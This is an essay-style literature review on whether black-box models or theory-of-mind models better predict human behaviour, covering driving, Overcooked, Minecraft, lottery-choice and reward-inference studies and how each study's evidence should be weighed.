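The authors removed the abstract's sentence that black-box approaches "eventually dominate" and specified there that the comparison concerns one autonomous driving task. In 2019, they predicted that their core findings, including the usefulness of black-box models when data are plentiful, would "find echoes in other tasks". In 2020, they described the work as a few data points based on hypothetical human behaviour, from one environment and one theory of mind.

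Choudhury et al. still expect a black-box model to outperform a theory-of-mind model on average, given enough data from the right distribution, and they treat their own environment as an exception. This position is reasonable, but the new experiments don't support it. It now rests on the general argument about bias and variance and on the 2019 results, which came from a task they no longer trust.

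The 2020 results don't refute the 2019 finding either. Choudhury et al. changed the task, the pre-training and the source of the network's data together, so a reader can't tell how much each change contributed to the different outcome. The 2020 results also come from far fewer training runs, which makes small differences between the methods less reliable. The revision does show that the network won't necessarily overtake the theory-of-mind model, even when the theory of mind is wrong and the network has excellent data.

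Many readers will never see the revision, because the conference proceedings contain the 2019 version and Caltech's online repository still lists the paper with its old abstract, which includes the withdrawn "eventually dominate" sentence. Chen, Fong and Soh (2022) cite the proceedings paper in *MIRROR* to support the claim that methods with a model of the person need far less data than model-free ones. Yang and colleagues cite the study as an example of a model with few parameters and strong built-in assumptions. Neither paper mentions the revision, but both versions of the study support the points they cite it for.

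The Alignment Newsletter covered the study before the revision and quoted the sentence in full. In it, Rohin Shah wrote that this kind of effect was a major reason to expect that the first powerful AI systems would be modular, and that more integrated systems trained end to end would replace them as data and computing power grow. Shah also said the result agreed with existing intuitions, so this forecast never rested on the driving study alone. But anyone who cites the study to support the forecast today is relying on the 2019 task.

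## Does the pattern hold with real people and in other tasks?

Nobody seems to have rerun the driving study independently. Researchers have tested parts of the same trade-off in other settings, some with real people, but mostly with a single amount of data. Such tests can show which model performs better with that much data, but not how much data it takes for one model to overtake the other. Dragan co-wrote the original study and most of these, so they are not fully independent of it.

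### Real drivers on unfamiliar roads

The closest test uses recordings of real traffic. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) compared a neural network with a theory-of-mind model that had learned how much drivers care about avoiding collisions, making progress and keeping to their lane. Each model received ten time steps of a car's motion and predicted the next 30. Both models also received the path the car would follow, so neither had to predict its route.

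In one experiment, they trained both models on 1,948 examples of cars leaving a roundabout by a single exit, then tested them on cars taking any exit. The table gives the average distance between predicted and real positions:

| Predictor | Familiar exit | All exits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.53 m | 2.96 m |
| Theory-of-mind model | 0.72 m | 0.80 m |
| Hybrid that switches between them | 0.54 m | 0.68 m |

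With fewer than 2,000 examples, the network predicted real drivers better than the theory-of-mind model did, as long as the drivers took the exit it was trained on. On the full set of exits, the network's error grew more than fivefold, while the theory-of-mind model's barely changed. So the network had enough data for one kind of situation and almost none for the others. The driving study plotted the number of samples, which doesn't show this difference.

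The hybrid uses the network by default and falls back on the theory-of-mind model when a classifier flags the network's prediction as probably bad. The classifier learned from the network's worst errors on the training data, and it seems to detect signs such as a predicted path that leaves the road. The more obvious method of training five networks and switching when they disagree still gave an error of 1.27 m, because the networks often made the same wrong prediction.

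Choudhury et al. had hoped for a hybrid that would rely less on theory of mind as data accumulated. Sun and colleagues instead switch according to the situation, which makes more sense if the problem is which situations the data covers. They measured only prediction error, though, and the 2020 driving experiments showed that a more accurate prediction can still lead to a worse plan. The recorded drivers also weren't reacting to a robot.

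### Cooking with a partner

Much of the later evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many onion soups as possible. Both players get the same reward, so an AI player does well only if it coordinates with its partner.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used the game to ask whether an AI player needs a model of people at all. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network to copy the players' actions (behaviour cloning), then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to work with this black-box model. They compared that agent with others that had trained only with copies of themselves (self-play) or with a population of other agents.

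A self-play agent in effect assumes that its partner plays the way it does. This is a crude theory of mind, in which the partner wants to deliver soup and is extremely good at it. The assumption does little harm in a competitive game, where an opponent's mistakes only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes can greatly reduce the score. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks an option worth 8 points if its partner responds well, but gets 1 point because the partner doesn't.

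The agent trained with the human model did much better than the self-play agents when paired with a simulated human, a second network trained to imitate human play from different games. With 60 real people recruited online, it did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the rigid self-play agents, which the simulated human can't do.

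This is good evidence against assuming that people play like an optimised agent, but much weaker evidence against theory of mind in general, because nobody fitted the self-play agents' assumptions to human data. The black-box model also had help from its 64 hand-designed input features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, and from a rule the researchers added to make it move at random when it got stuck. When they used the cloned model in a planner, the planner got caught in loops with the simulated human, whose behaviour differed slightly from the model's.

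*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later compared training on human recordings with training on populations of simulated partners, again testing with real players. Contrary to earlier published results, it found human data highly effective, especially in a more complex kitchen. Using a generative model to produce many different partners improved results further, because a single cloned player covers only some of the ways people play.

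### Noisy rationality and people's habits

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the standard goal-based model on the recordings of real Overcooked players. This model, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, is the one that inverse reinforcement learning used for the approximately rational driver, with two parameters added:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

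Here $\tau$ is a whole sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. When $\beta$ is zero, the reward has no influence on what they do, and as $\beta$ grows, their behavior approaches optimal.

The model treats every departure from the best action as fresh noise. Once it knows the current state, nothing the person did earlier changes its prediction. But people have habits, and someone who walked the long way round a counter five times will probably do so a sixth time. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore applied the same formula to policies:

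$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to earn. The person has one policy and keeps to it, so each action is evidence about which policy it is.

They illustrate the difference with a commuter who keeps taking a longer route to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commuter has one of two habits: taking the short route nine days out of ten, or the long route nine days out of ten. The short-route habit earns more reward, so the model starts by giving it a probability of 0.75. The chance of the long route on the first day is then

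$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.3$$

If the commuter takes the long route that day, the odds that they have the long-route habit go from 1:3 to 3:1, and the predicted chance of the long route on the second day rises to 0.7. After four days on the long route, it is about 0.9. Noisy rationality with the same starting estimate would still predict 0.3 on the fifth day.

In all three kitchens tested, noisy rationality predicted real players no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted them almost as well as behaviour cloning did, although it had no data on human play beforehand and learned about each player only during a game of about three minutes.

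The poor result for noisy rationality is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because most of the players' actions were "stay", meaning they did nothing, and a model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. Even a version of the policy distribution with no information about the reward seemed to do well until Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions. Noisy rationality did better without them, though still worse than the other two. The policy distribution also had an advantage because it used the game's exact reward, which a car on a real road would have to estimate.

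The researchers tested collaboration only with simulated partners. Agents trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with noisy rationality. Letting an agent remember what its partner had done made little difference, even though learning a person's habits is the main point of the model. The researchers suggest that agents with memory may be hard to train.

The policy distribution assumes, as theory-of-mind models do, that people pursue a reward, which is why it needs so little data. Like a black-box model, it can represent consistent quirks that its designers didn't specify. But it gives very bad policies a low probability, so it may fail with someone who plays very badly.

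### Starting a network from good play

Yang and colleagues combined the two approaches differently. They trained a network by self-play in randomly generated kitchens until it played almost optimally, then tuned it on recordings of human play. The assumption that people try to do well is built only into the network's starting weights, and enough data can override it. This is similar to Wilson's argument that a model can be flexible and still favour certain explanations.

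They tested the models in five unfamiliar kitchens. The network trained only by behaviour cloning never delivered a soup, while the one that started from optimal play did. Yet the behaviour-cloned network had a slightly lower prediction loss, 1.60 against 1.70. The humans in the data waited about half the time, and this network had reduced its loss by predicting too much waiting.

All the humans in this study were simulated. The main one was a program that planned its way to the next task and waited at random on half its steps, so a network that already played well had little left to learn except when to wait. The test therefore strongly favoured the hybrid, much as the baseline human in the driving study favoured theory of mind. Preliminary tests with two other simulated humans gave similar results.

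Yang et al. also trained AI partners to work with each model. Partners trained with the hybrid earned the most reward in almost every kitchen, sometimes by a small margin. Those trained with the plain cloned network did worse than self-play agents, the opposite of what Carroll et al. found. This is probably because the cloned network had to handle many kitchens without hand-designed features, and was a much poorer model of the player. Assuming that people are nearly perfect can work better than using a black-box model that hasn't learned enough.

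### Three kinds of model in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared goal-based, data-driven and mixed models on the same real players. They wanted to train an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft without being shown the blueprint. To train it, they needed a model of the person, so they recorded 18 games by five people, who could see the blueprint.

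The goal-based models were agents trained by reinforcement learning to build the house, with no human data. The black-box models used behaviour cloning. The mixed models used a method called piKL, which searches through possible actions for ones that make progress on the house while favouring those that the cloned network considers humanlike. The table shows the stronger goal-based model and the versions of the other two that used all the recordings:

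| Model | Prediction loss, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Black-box (behaviour cloning) | 1.89 | 41% |
| Mixed (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The cloned network typically gave the player's actual next action a probability of about 15%, compared with about 0.1% for the goal-based model, assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual. But the cloned network built far too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its building speed close to real people's.

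This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that theory of mind works better when data are scarce, even though 18 games were enough for the black-box model to predict far better than the goal-based models. The goal-based models were not fitted to any human data, so they didn't even account for how slowly people build. In the driving study, the theory-of-mind model's weights were fitted to the driver's behaviour, but this study included no such model. The cloned network was also given the blueprint as input, so it didn't have to infer what the player wanted.

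Laidlaw and colleagues chose the mixed model to train their assistant because assistants trained with it generally worked best with the other human models. Real people then rated this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. The two AI assistants differed in much more than the model of the person, so the ratings don't show how much the mixed model contributed.

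### Strong assumptions that aren't about goals

A designer can also build in assumptions about people without treating them as maximising a reward. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, ran a tournament in which entrants used data on 210 problems to predict how real people would choose between lotteries in 60 new ones.

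The winner was a machine-learning system that took as inputs the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST and the separate tendencies behind them. The organisers scored each entry by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winner scored 23.7 and a purely psychological model came second with 22.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20. One entry is weak evidence of what the best theory-free model could have done, but the ranking fits the claim that good assumptions help when data are limited.

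The choice of theory mattered a great deal. On a subset of the problems, Plonsky and colleagues gave a standard learning algorithm the predictions of different theories. The algorithm scored 16.75 with BEAST and 7.57 with the next best theory, a version of the much better known prospect theory.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that people often follow simple routines. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes many short programs that could explain a person's recent moves. ROTE gives more weight to the programs that fit those moves best, then runs them to predict what the person will do next. After observing 20 steps of a real person's play in a grid world, ROTE predicted the following moves with about 33% accuracy. A method that infers goals and beliefs was 16% accurate, and ROTE also beat behaviour cloning.

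However, the researchers had asked the players to act out routines such as patrolling the grid clockwise, which suits a method that looks for routines. The goal-inference method scored zero with two of the three small language models they tried, so its poor result may be due more to those models than to inferring goals. When a player had an aim, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, human observers predicted the moves better than ROTE did.

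### Predicting people is not the same as knowing what they want

These studies mostly score a model by how well it predicts people or how well an agent performs with it. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, often need the person's reward function itself. A theory-of-mind model provides one, unlike a black-box model, but the reward it infers is reliable only if the model correctly describes how people act on what they want.

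Consider a driver who goes straight over a patch of ice. Perhaps the driver saw the ice and doesn't mind the risk of sliding, or perhaps the driver minds very much but didn't notice it. A model based on either explanation can make the same prediction, but a car that wants to help should warn only the second driver. More recordings of the same behaviour may not settle the matter. In the extreme case,

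$$\arg\max_a R(a) = \arg\min_a \big(-R(a)\big)$$

so someone who perfectly pursues a reward acts exactly like someone who perfectly avoids its opposite.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who overlook things like ice. They found that standard inverse reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to recover how these drivers make decisions. Their method estimated the drivers' attentional biases from 125 short drives each. It was less reliable for the biases with the worst potential consequences, such as a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the danger made the simulated drivers pay attention anyway. The method was also given the drivers' rewards and only had to work out what they overlooked, which is easier than inferring both at once.

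Laidlaw and Dragan argue from their Overcooked results that if noisy rationality can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't be trusted to infer an unknown reward from what they do. They expect the policy distribution to infer rewards better, but they didn't test this.

Another option is to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to model the person's planning process, then used it to infer the reward. Because behaviour alone can't separate the reward from the planning process, they also had to assume either that some of the person's rewards were known or that the person was close to optimal. Learning the planning process could give better estimates of the reward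 than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a trainable approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need both learning from data and built-in knowledge of human biases.
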